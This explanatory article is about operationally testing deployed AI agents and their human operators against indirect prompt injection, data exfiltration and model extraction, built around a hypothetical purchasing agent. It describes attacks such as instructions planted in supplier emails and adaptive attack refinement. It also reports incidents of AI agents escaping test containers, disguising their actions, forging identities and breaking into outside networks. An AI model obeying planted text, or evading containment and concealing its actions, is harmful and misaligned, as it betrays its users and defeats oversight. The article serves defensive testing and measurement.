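# Testing deployed AI agents and their operators against prompt injection and model theft

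## What it means to test an agent together with its operator

An AI agent is a language model with tools, memory and a control loop, which is software that feeds the result of each step back to the model until the task is complete. Besides answering questions about a supplier as a chatbot would, an agent can look the supplier up, compare its price with last year's and write the order. Businesses now let agents read mail, browse the web, run code and change files, usually with a person assigning the tasks and approving some of the actions. Much of what these agents read comes from strangers, who therefore have some influence over what the agents do.

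Security testers attack agents and count how often the attacks work. Many of these tests examine a model or an agent on its own. An operational test (a term from armed forces' trials of new equipment) examines the whole system with its typical users, under conditions like those of actual use and against a realistic attacker. This takes more time and people, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the people and surroundings change the result.

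### A purchasing agent and the people around it

Suppose a firm that makes pumps uses an agent to buy parts. The agent reads suppliers' emails, queries a database of the prices the firm pays each supplier, and writes the replies. One of the firm's buyers is the operator, the person who gives the agent tasks, watches it, and approves or stops its actions. She gives it tasks every morning and has to approve each message before it goes out. The firm's security staff are the defenders, who watch the logs and mail traffic for signs of attack. They do not read the agent's drafts, but unlike the buyer, they can see weeks of traffic at once.

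From here on, "operator" means the buyer at her desk and people in her position, because in a test of the whole arrangement an attacker has to get past her decision. Company documents often use the word differently. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, applies it to the companies and individuals that reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface, typically to build a product. According to the document, these operators often do not follow the conversation as it happens, and the person typing is a "user". The EU's AI Act defines the word more broadly. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an operator is any provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. On either usage, the pump maker would be the operator and the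 buyer would not.

A supplier might put a sentence in the small print of a quotation telling the buyer's agent to recommend that quotation over cheaper ones. If the agent does so, this is a successful prompt injection, because text the agent read has made it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The attack is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes prompt injection as exploiting this joining of untrusted input to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. Its glossary calls the attack "direct" when the user types it and "indirect" when the text arrives through a document or web page. The purchasing agent is exposed to the indirect kind, which is what "prompt injection" means below. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to get round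 restrictions on what the model may produce. Developers train models to resist prompt injection. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions inside a shared email as information about the email, not as commands, but they concede that training is imperfect and that behaviour may fall short of the aim.

Another supplier wants to know what its rivals charge, so it plants text that leads the agent to look up their prices and put them in the reply. This is data exfiltration, the movement of protected information to someone not entitled to it. Here the injection causes the exfiltration, but either can happen without the other. The agent might quote a rival's price while negotiating, with no planted text in its inbox, and an injection that only changes a recommendation leaks nothing.

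Model extraction takes more patience. Suppose the firm has trained its model further on ten years of its own negotiations. A competitor poses as a handful of suppliers, sends thousands of enquiries, and trains its own model on the replies until it bargains much like the original. NIST's glossary defines model extraction more narrowly, as an attack that extracts details of a model's architecture or parameters, but below the term also covers copying a model's behaviour by querying it. It does not cover breaking into a server and taking the stored parameter files, which is weight theft and is dealt with by ordinary computer security. The buyer can do little to stop extraction, since each reply, taken alone, is a proper answer to a proper enquiry. The defenders have a better chance because they can see the volume of enquiries.

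### Model, agent, deployed system

A test of the purchasing arrangement could examine the model, the agent, or the deployed system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these three nested levels for military agents. To test the model, the firm's testers could give it a batch of emails with planted instructions and count how often its answers comply. To test the agent, they would run the same model inside its software, with its memory, the price database and the mail tool. A test of the deployed system would also include the buyer, the defenders, and the office's rules and workload.

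A model's good score does not show that an agent built on it will also score well. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an injection can only spoil an answer until the model holds credentials or can act, after which it can cause disclosure or an unauthorised change. A model's text can also refuse a harmful request while its tool calls carry it out, as in work by Cartagena and Teixeira cited in *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

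In their own experiment, Wei and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the software around it. They built 120 cases in which an agent works through a long session of ordinary office requests and meets hostile content in one place, which may be a file of working instructions, an email or a web page. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40.0 percent of cases under one agent framework, OpenClaw, and in 48.6 percent under another, Nanobot. For hostile email, the channel that matters most to the pump maker, the figures were 45.0 and 62.5 percent. The most dangerous channel was instruction files under OpenClaw and email under Nanobot. The benchmark has only 40 email cases, so the gap of 17.5 points is about one and a half standard errors, and luck may account for part of it. Still, a tester with only the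 model's score would have had no reason to check for a difference between frameworks. Nobody approved outgoing mail in these sessions, so the results don't show how often attacks would succeed in an office where a buyer does.

What the buyer adds takes one line of arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of attacks in which the agent drafts a harmful message, and *h* the share of those messages that the operator stops. If a harmful message can leave only through her, the share of attacks that succeed against the deployed system is

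*s* = *a* × (1 − *h*).

In an invented example, one model drafts a leaking email in 10 percent of attacks, but the drafts are clumsy and the buyer stops 80 percent of them, so *s* is 2 percent. A second model does so in only 5 percent of attacks, but its drafts read like any other reply and she stops only 10 percent of them, so *s* is 4.5 percent. The second model scores better when tested alone, but the system that uses it leaks more often. Because *h* depends on what the agent writes, and on what the attacker gets it to write, testers cannot measure *h* with one agent and reuse the value for another.

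An operator's safeguards can also protect an agent that follows planted instructions. If the database shows the agent only the prices of the supplier it is writing to, no planted sentence will make it reveal a rival's. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports a small experiment on a structural safeguard, one that does not rely on the model's resistance, with 30 malicious and 20 harmless cases for each of two models, DeepSeek-chat and Llama 3.1 8B. No attack succeeded against either model and every harmless task was completed, although compliance with the planted instructions was about 32 percent. The attacks were few and fixed, but a tester who measured only compliance would have called the system unsafe.

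Leaving the operator out of a test matters because many products depend on one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. All of them involved people in security in some way, and 15 asked people to approve individual actions at run time. Some vendors have begun to move away from this. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automated check would take over most approvals by default for many users of its programming agent. Such a check then becomes part of the system under test, which is the exact model version, agent software, tools, memory, permissions and people that a test examines.

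### The assurance case

Engineers justify confidence in a system by writing an assurance case, which consists of a claim about what the system will do, evidence from tests and other sources, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. For the purchasing agent, the claim might be that it will disclose one supplier's prices to another in fewer than 3 of every 100 attempts by a supplier who has only an email account. The claim would cover version 3.2 on a named model, with read access to the price database and a buyer approving all outgoing mail. The evidence might be a two-week trial with 300 attempts and two disclosures. If the attempts were independent, the true rate under the conditions of the trial is very probably below 2.5 percent. The engineers would then have to explain why the trial is a fair guide to what suppliers will manage next year.

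The claim is long because its details are essential. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots and other physical systems, calls for the top claim to specify the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating domain, who has authority over what, and the criteria for acceptable risk. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that a security claim should report how well the agent does its job alongside the attack results. Otherwise, a purchasing agent that never answered its mail would look secure because it disclosed no prices.

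Richard and colleagues think that for agents the weak part is the argument linking the evidence to the claim. A firm can write a precise claim and collect plenty of evidence that still doesn't support it, because an agent's behaviour in a trial no longer corresponds to its behaviour in service in the way that older test methods assume. If no one examines the argument, the file looks complete but gives the claim very little support.

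### From passing the test to resisting attack

The step that needs examining runs from "the system passed the test" to "the system will resist attack in service". Written out, it has five premises:

1. The testers counted successful attacks properly.
2. The attackers in the test were as strong as the real ones.
3. The operators behaved as they do at work.
4. The conditions of the test matched those of service.
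5. The system has not changed since.

If all five hold, real attackers should succeed about as rarely as the testers did. If one fails, the system may still be secure, but the test no longer gives much reason to think so. Learning from a successful attack requires fewer assumptions. When a tester with an ordinary email account gets a rival's price out of the purchasing agent, the firm has learned that this can happen, even if the tester was less skilled than the best attackers.

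If an attack gets the agent to draft an email with a rival's price in it and the buyer rejects the draft, a test of the agent should record a successful attack, but a test of the deployed system should record a failed one. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) objects that the criterion varies between carrying out the planted instruction, calling a particular tool, and leaking a particular string. One rate then mixes failures of different kinds, and rates from different papers are not comparable.

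Anthropic's announcement, which reports a favorable result for its own product, illustrates why the strength of the attackers matters. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the automated check switched on. However, the attacks were tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result does not show how the system would fare against an adaptive attacker, who watches how the current system responds and changes the attack accordingly. *AgentCanary* (2026) compared a fixed set of direct injections with versions refined using the agent's feedback. The refined versions exposed failures that the fixed set missed, but in some cases they also drew more cautious responses from the agent, so adaptation does not always help the attacker.

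It is harder to know whether people act in a test as they do at work. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and, partway through, swapped one approval request for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, stopped it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual, but they were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful. These effects may not cancel out. In real use, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, but this doesn't show how carefully they review them, because most of the requests are presumably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

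Test conditions can differ from real use in ways nobody thinks to write down. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the task, the hostile content, the agent software and the criterion of success the same and changed only where the content entered. One model could look safer than another at one entry point and less safe at a different one. Repeating the user's instruction to the model, a common defence, cut attacks substantially when the content was in a tool's output but left much more of the risk when it was in the tool's description. The pump maker's testers might plant all their text in email bodies, while a real supplier puts his in the catalogue that feeds the price database. A mismatch can also make a system look less safe than it is. The Trajectory Labs trial, for example, left out the safeguards built into Anthropic's and OpenAI's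 own browser extensions.

Test results can also go out of date. Trajectory Labs had also tested Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, but Anthropic noted in a footnote to its announcement that OpenAI had released a new version of its automated reviewer the week before, which could change the results. Part of the comparison was therefore out of date when it was published. An agent can also change without a new release. After three months, the purchasing agent's memory holds notes on which suppliers are reliable, and some of those notes are based on what the suppliers wrote about themselves. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable product, a fairly stable body of evidence and changes that people manage, and autonomous AI systems put all three in doubt. The firm's claim about version 3.2 must therefore also state which changes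 to the model, the software or the memory would require a new test.

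## What makes a test operational

The pump maker's claim about version 3.2 rests on a two-week trial with 300 attempts. The trial is operational because it includes the buyers and security staff doing their usual work and gives the attacker no more access than a real supplier has. Feeding the same 300 emails to the model overnight would have cost far less and produced a similar write-up, but it would not have been operational. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), from the US military's research agency DARPA, defines an operational test as one in an environment that closely matches the one the system will face in contested use, with a red team playing the adversary. A red team is a group with permission to attack as a real opponent would. The definition leaves out the system's users, whom the US Defense Department covers in a separate manual.

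### Neighbouring kinds of test

Engineers who are still building an agent run developmental tests to find out what to fix. They pick the cases, know the right answers and change the software between runs, so a good final score partly reflects tuning to those cases. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has different officials oversee developmental and operational testing. Each kind of testing also has its own manuals, such as *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026).

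A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. It makes models easy to compare, but it usually leaves out the people around them, and a realistic environment does not make up for that. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had models try to break into it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But the network had no real users, no security operations centre and nobody responding to incidents, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove a model could evade a capable security team.

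In a penetration test, specialists look for a way in and report what they find, often with the owner's help. One success is enough, so they have no reason to estimate how often an attack succeeds. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists the Defense Department's steps for cybersecurity, which end with a cooperative penetration assessment and then an adversarial one. Bastian found that only the early steps existed for the security of AI itself, up to the search for weaknesses in isolation. The pump maker would benefit from hiring a penetration tester before it pays for a trial. The tester might discover in an afternoon that text in a supplier's catalogue reaches the agent, but could not tell the firm how often its buyers would approve what the agent then writes.

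Assessors can also score products without attacking them. The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), an assessment by independent researchers in the second quarter of 2026, rated 100 commercial and publicly available agents on how exposed they are, how much damage they could do and how well they are defended. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports that 98 percent of them combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act on the outside world. The purchasing agent has all three. The researchers also found that 83 percent of claimed defences lacked independent verification.

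In that figure, "independent" means only that the evidence comes from public sources rather than a vendor's confidential documents, according to Eugene Neelou, who leads the project. The other 17 percent may therefore include defences that no outsider has attacked. Scoring from documents can cover a hundred products in a quarter, which operational trials could not, and it gives purchasers good questions to ask, but it cannot show how often attacks succeed. A product's score also may not apply to a particular firm's installation, since AIRQ found that two builds of the same platform could differ by more than whole classes of agent do.

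### The Defense Department's manual

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and sets out how the US armed forces should test AI in operational conditions. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, though the department intends to add both when test procedures mature. The manual therefore does not bind testers of language-model agents. Much of it would still be relevant to them, because many of its requirements concern the users and the independence of the test, which matter for any type of model.

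Under the manual, testers evaluate the human-machine team. They examine how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it goes outside the range in which it performs as expected. They also check the instructions users receive, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and prevent a bad outcome. For the pump maker, this means testing whether the buyer would notice a price that should not be in a reply, and whether she would stop the message or just delete the price and send the rest. The manual gives no pass mark, so testers must decide what is good enough for each system.

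Testers must also keep an independent test set that the developers do not see. Developers train the model on one dataset, tune it on another, and share a separate test set with the testers so that both sides score the model consistently. The independent set has no cases in common with any of these. It has to resemble the conditions in which the model will be used, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike the training data. The testers get access to the developers' training data and the model's specifications.

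The equivalent for prompt injection is a set of attacks that neither the model's developer nor the agent's builder has seen. Such a set is harder to keep private if a firm reaches its model through another company's service, because every attack email passes through that company's servers. The firm should make sure the company will not train on the traffic. Otherwise, the model might score better next year only because it was trained on the attacks.

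The manual requires live-fire testing, which examines among other things whether a system survives attack, to include several kinds of attack, including data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. Interrogation means querying a system to obtain information or responses. Evasion, the closest of these to prompt injection, means manipulating or deceiving a system so that it does not work as intended. "Extraction" sounds like model theft, but the glossary defines it as "retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques", which describes a good deal of ordinary data analysis. The drafters presumably meant something hostile, since the word appears in a list of attacks, but a tester could satisfy the definition without trying to copy a model. A firm that borrows the list should write its own definition of extraction.

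The exclusion of generative AI still stood in July 2026, when the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed the manual with its original date and no changes. The February 2026 manual on cyber developmental testing is listed separately and does not replace it. The department may revise its test policies. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, made 13 recommendations for changing them, including more iterative testing and continuing input from users, and the department fully agreed with seven.

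### DARPA's SABER programme

The manual lists attacks but does not provide a team able to carry them out. DARPA announced SABER in March 2025 to build one. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers had demonstrated most attacks on AI in laboratories, where they had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. DARPA treats these results as an upper bound on the attacks' effect, and considers it an open question how much of that effect would remain with bad light, weather, movement and an attacker who lacks access.

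This reasoning applies only partly to prompt injection. A laboratory tester who can put any text anywhere in the agent's input has more access than a supplier, which raises the measured success rate. But a fixed list of attacks can lower it, so her result could be too high or too low.

The hypothesis of DARPA's SABER program is that a red team with up-to-date methods assesses AI-enabled battlefield systems more effectively than a team without them. The team combines methods from physical deception, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare into sequences. DARPA planned two exercises, each lasting nine months and containing four experiments. In one, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a goal, and in the other it tries to make autonomous drones fail their missions. The attackers receive no passwords or model weights in advance. *Securing Artificial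 Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (DARPA, 2025) adds that the agency will vary how much the attackers know about the system, and that the red team's score will also reflect how far it degrades a human supervisor's decisions.

Both sides have baselines. The defenders' baseline is the system's performance with no attack, such as the vehicle's average speed. The attackers' baseline comes from the first experiment, in which the red team uses only existing tools. DARPA then expects the team's effectiveness to rise above that baseline by 10 percent in the third month, 20 percent in the sixth and 40 percent in the ninth. It calculates effectiveness as

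*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*).

Here *P* is performance under attack divided by performance without it, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from zero to one, and the weights *θ* add up to one. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. If the first experiment gives *P* = 0.8, *T* = 0.6 and *C* = 0.4, then *R* is about 1.54. To raise *R* by 40 percent through damage alone, the team would have to cut the vehicle from 80 to about 43 percent of its normal speed. It could also reach the target with no extra damage by cutting both the time and cost of the attack by about three-quarters. Both changes help an attacker, but a defender would respond to them differently, so anyone who uses the formula should report its three parts as well as the total.

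Language models are outside SABER's scope. DARPA told a prospective bidder who asked about them that the programme concerns discriminative AI, which classifies or interprets data. Bastian, who manages the programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that industry was already red-teaming language models and neglecting the older kind of machine learning used on the battlefield.

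Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award that includes taking part in field tests. Both describe work still to be done and give no results. Figures may be slow to appear even after the exercises, because participants need security clearances and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

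### A test plan for the purchasing agent

The pump maker can use the withheld attacks, the study of users and the two baselines, even though neither the manual nor SABER was meant for an agent like its own. The plan below fits the trial of 300 attempts, and its other numbers are invented.

The operators are six buyers, including the newest, who use the agent every day. Security staff or volunteers would be easier to recruit but would probably read drafts more suspiciously than a busy buyer. Each buyer keeps her normal workload and approves about 60 messages a day. All six agree to a test of the purchasing system at some point during the next six months, but the firm does not tell them which weeks or suppliers it will involve. Announcing the test on the first morning would put everyone on guard, and complete secrecy would mean deceiving staff who had never agreed to take part. The firm also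 promises that managers will not see individual results. Without that promise, a sensible buyer who suspects a test will reject everything doubtful until it is over, and the firm will not learn how buyers behave in an ordinary week.

The first week contains no attacks. Testers record how many enquiries the agent handles correctly and how many harmless drafts the buyers reject. They later use these figures as the defenders' baseline to check whether the firm achieved a low leak rate by getting less work done.

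The attackers then write as 20 invented suppliers, whose accounts the testers opened months earlier and used for ordinary correspondence. Like real suppliers, they know that the firm uses an agent and how it replies. They may change their approach in response to its replies, but they do not see the agent's drafts, the database or the buyers' decisions. A separate, smaller group of attackers gets the agent's written instructions and a copy of the agent to practise on, as a former employee might, and the testers report this group's results separately.

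The attackers' budget is two people for two weeks, plus $2,000 for automated help. A trial that allowed only handwritten attacks would probably underrate a very small competitor, which could afford automated help too. On Zero Energy, AISI's median cost per run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Those models had their safeguards off, so a supplier with an ordinary subscription would get less assistance, and breaking into a network is a different job from writing a persuasive quotation.

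The defenders work their normal shifts with their normal tools, and nobody warns them about the trial. If they block one of the invented suppliers, the attackers lose that account, as they would in a real attack. One senior manager, who neither builds the agent nor attacks it, has the full list of test accounts. She can therefore tell alarms caused by the trial from those caused by a real attack, which could come in the same fortnight.

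Fitting 300 attacks into ten working days makes the trial less realistic, especially for the defenders. The six buyers approve about 3,600 messages in that time, so there is one attack for every twelve messages. This affects the buyers less than the ratio suggests, because they see only what the agent drafts. If the agent writes a harmful reply to a tenth of the attacks, each buyer sees about five such replies in two weeks, fewer than one in a hundred of her approvals. The estimate of what buyers catch would then rest on about 30 drafts, not 300. The defenders, however, face thirty hostile emails a day, which are much easier to notice than the handful a careful competitor would send, so the trial may make them look better than they are. Spreading the attacks over ten weeks would help, but it would delay the results and increase the risk that the model changes partway through.

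Testers should log enough to reconstruct every attempt: the exact version of the system, the incoming email, what the agent looked up, every tool call, the draft, the buyer's decision and how long she took, any alarm, and the contents of the agent's memory before and after. The agent must not be able to write to these logs, because it could alter the evidence of what it did. Croxton (2026), in *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*, reports that AI agents disguised their actions as they escaped from their containers.

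### Realism and harm to outsiders

The OpenAI breakout also shows that a test can affect people who never agreed to take part. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, an AI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the live network of an outside company, Hugging Face. According to Croxton, hundreds of agents were involved. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that evaluations it had misconfigured had reached real organisations. In August, Tucker's *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data* (2026) reported on an experiment in which agents with difficult missions forged identities and escaped their sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain them.

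OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their agents could attack. In the pump maker's trial, the agent is the target and its tools are a database and a mailbox, so the danger is smaller. But the attackers' automated help could act outside its instructions, and a misled purchasing agent could email a stranger or cause an honest supplier to lose an order.

A closed simulation avoids most of this, but it leaves out the people the trial is meant to observe. The pump maker can keep its buyers in the trial and still protect outsiders by placing the safeguards after the point of measurement, which is the buyer's decision to approve or reject the draft. A mail gateway that the agent cannot alter can then send the testers any replies addressed to invented suppliers and hold anything addressed to someone the firm has never dealt with. The attacks involve only parts sold by invented suppliers at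 invented prices, so they put no real supplier's prices or orders at risk. After the trial, the firm restores the agent's memory from an earlier copy, since the agent may have noted something false about a real company.

These arrangements make the test somewhat less realistic. A buyer may wonder why the firm suddenly wants an unfamiliar valve from a company she has never heard of. The firm can make this less likely by introducing the parts and suppliers months ahead. The test loses more realism if the agent also browses the web, because testers have no right to plant text on a stranger's website and must use copies of pages instead. An open internet connection would be more realistic, but it would add little to a trial of email attacks, and the events of July suggest that it could do considerable harm.

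Whatever the design, testers should check that the containment works before relying on it. A security company helped AISI build Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture, but a misconfigured router still let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Nobody outside was affected, but the models started from a better position than AISI intended. The pump maker's testers can check the gateway by trying to send a harmless message from the agent's account to an outside address they own. If the message arrives, the gateway needs fixing before the test starts.

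The plan should also include rules for stopping the trial. It ends after 300 attempts or when the attackers' budget runs out. The testers do not end it as soon as the rate looks good, because stopping at a favourable moment tends to make the reported rate too low. The senior manager can halt it early if a test message reaches anyone outside the list, if a real supplier's price leaves the firm, or if the defenders find a genuine attack that needs their full attention. She needs a way to cut off the agent's mail and tools that does not depend on the agent's cooperation. If she halts the trial, the testers report the attempts made so far and the reason for stopping, which may itself be an important finding about version 3.2, for example if the agent wrote to a stranger.

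## Counting successful attacks

The pump maker's trial produced two disclosures in 300 attempts, a success rate of 0.7 percent. The same logs could also support a rate of 15 or 50 percent with no miscounting, because the rate depends on which events the testers count as a success and on what they divide by. How far anyone can trust the rate depends on how many of the 300 attempts really differed from one another.

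### What counts as a success

Suppose the logs show that the agent looked up a rival's prices in 45 of the 300 attacks, and that in 30 of those it then drafted a reply containing a price. The buyers rejected 28 of the drafts and approved two. The defenders spotted one of the two the next morning but missed the other. The success rate is 15 percent if an attempted disclosure counts as a success, 10 percent if the agent must complete a draft, 0.7 percent if the message must leave the firm, and 0.3 percent if it must also go unnoticed.

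The agent's builder learns most from the first two figures, which show how often planted text steers the software. The firm's claim about version 3.2 concerns the third. The fourth matters because a supplier whose leak nobody notices can do it again. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public attack competition with a similar condition. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. Defenders with access to the logs might still have noticed, so a rate counted that way doesn't measure the same thing as the pump maker's fourth figure either.

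The count also depends on how exactly the agent must carry out the attacker's goal. On the AgentDojo test bed, *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of one defence, counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the planted goal with the required details, such as the right recipient. In another set of tests, DirectInject, an attack succeeds as soon as the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool. Under the first rule, an attack would count as a failure if the purchasing agent sent a rival's price to a mistyped address, even though the price had left the firm.

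Someone or something also has to apply the criterion, and testers with thousands of transcripts often use a language model as the judge. Let *α* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures it mistakes for successes. On average the testers will then measure

*t* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*).

When attacks rarely work, false successes can outnumber real ones. If the true rate is 2 percent and the judge has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the measured rate is about 6.7 percent, and nearly three-quarters of the recorded successes are false. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rates are 46 and 60 percent because the judge makes different kinds of mistake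 on the two systems. They recommend checking the judge separately for each system and each attack method. This is easy for the pump maker, since a person can read 30 drafts in an hour.

### What the testers divide by

The attackers' 300 emails might form 60 threads, sent from 20 supplier accounts run by two people. If the two disclosures went to different accounts run by the same person, the attackers succeeded in 0.7 percent of attempts, 3.3 percent of sessions (if one thread is one session) and 10 percent of accounts, and one of the two attackers obtained a price.

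The firm stated its claim per attempt, and 0.7 percent is well below its limit of 3 percent. A sales director at a rival supplier would care more about the accounts, because he wants to know whether a determined competitor will end up with his prices. Another 300 hopeless emails from the attackers would also have halved the rate per attempt without making the firm any safer.

Published rates vary in the same way. Participants in the competition made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2 percent of attempts or 12.8 percent of submissions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, took part in the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* leads with a count by model, reporting that participants successfully attacked all 13 at least once.

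### Tasks the agent still finishes

Besides the attack success rate, testers need to measure how much of its ordinary work the agent still does. The usual definitions come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a test bed of simulated banking, travel, office and chat tools that researchers at ETH Zurich built. Each attacked case pairs a user's task with a task planted by the attacker. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. *Utility under attack*, or task completion under attack, is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects. If the pump maker's 300 attack emails each also contain an ordinary question about delivery, and the agent answers 246 of these questions correctly without touching a rival's prices, its task completion under attack is 82 percent.

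A defence can make an agent look secure by stopping it from completing its tasks. *CT0* (2026) reports a test on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks each. With no guard, the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when not attacked, and 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded. One guard cut successful attacks to 4, but the agent completed only 13 tasks when not attacked. A filter that looks for fixed text patterns stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 with no guard. Another guard let 2 attacks succeed, and the number of tasks completed without an attack fell by only one, so a large loss is avoidable.

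Testing a defence only on ordinary work can miss the harm it does when the agent is under attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, tested a detector called PromptGuard on an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. With no attacks, the agent completed 64 percent of its tasks, slightly more than without the detector. Under one family of attacks, the detector cut the attack success rate from 46 percent to 0.2 percent, but the agent finished only 16 percent of its users' tasks, half as many as without the detector. The detector discards any document it flags, including the data the agent needs. A competitor of the pump maker could therefore put one suspicious sentence into a shared catalogue and stop the agent from reading the rest of it.

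An agent may also hold off on acting when no guard is in place. *Render Before Reading* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default instructions. The agent often put off financial actions because it lacked details, so the experimenters told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for more. The zero rate under the default instructions would mostly have measured the agent's hesitation, which might disappear as soon as a customer rewrote those instructions.

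The measure's name can also mislead, because papers define it differently. He and colleagues count a user's task as completed even if the agent also carried out the attacker's task. By that count, under the stronger of two attacks, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 92.5 percent of tasks with an earlier defence called SecOPD and 90 percent with PIPETTE, the training method they propose. But the attackers succeeded in 30 percent of the SecOPD cases and 5 percent of the PIPETTE cases. The original AgentDojo definition excludes cases where the attacker succeeded, so under it SecOPD would score at most 70 percent and PIPETTE at least 85 percent.

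### Repeated tries

A supplier whose first email fails can send another. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each malicious email has a 3.4 percent chance of succeeding (*p* = 3.4 percent), a supplier who sends one every working day for a month, or 20 emails, has about a 50 percent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

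Comparing the success rates of two attacks is misleading when one gets more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, in which one scored 89 percent and the other 31. The first got 392 responses to each harmful request and needed only one to work, while the second got a single response. A request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

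The formula assumes that every scenario is equally easy to attack, which is seldom true. If 10 of 100 planted requests work 34 percent of the time and the other 90 never work, the average success rate on a first try is still 3.4 percent. After 20 tries at each, nearly all of the 10 have succeeded and none of the 90 have, so the rate is about 10 percent, while the formula gives 50 percent. When scenarios vary in difficulty, putting an average into the formula always overstates what plain repetition achieves.

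CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that its staff used five planted tasks to attack an agent running on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024. The average success rate was 57 percent after one try and 80 percent after 25, whereas the formula would give almost 100. If repeated tries at the same task were independent, at least one of the five tasks must have had a success rate of about 6 percent or less per try.

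But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one whose account the defenders block gets fewer tries than planned. It is safest to measure the curve directly, by recording how many tries each scenario took and reporting the share of scenarios broken after one, five and 20 tries.

### When no attack succeeds

The true success rate can be above zero even if every attack in a test fails. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives an upper 95 percent bound of about 3/*n*. If all 300 of the pump maker's attempts had failed, the firm could have said that the rate was probably below 1 percent.

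Reports often omit the upper bound when no attack succeeds. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) compares two further-trained versions of a Llama model on AgentDojo. It gives an attack success rate of 0.91 percent for one, with an interval from 0.30 to 2.42 percent, and 0.00 percent for the other, with no interval. The published percentages fit 330 cases per version, so the upper bound for the second is about 0.9 percent. The difference of three cases is too small to show which version resists attack better.

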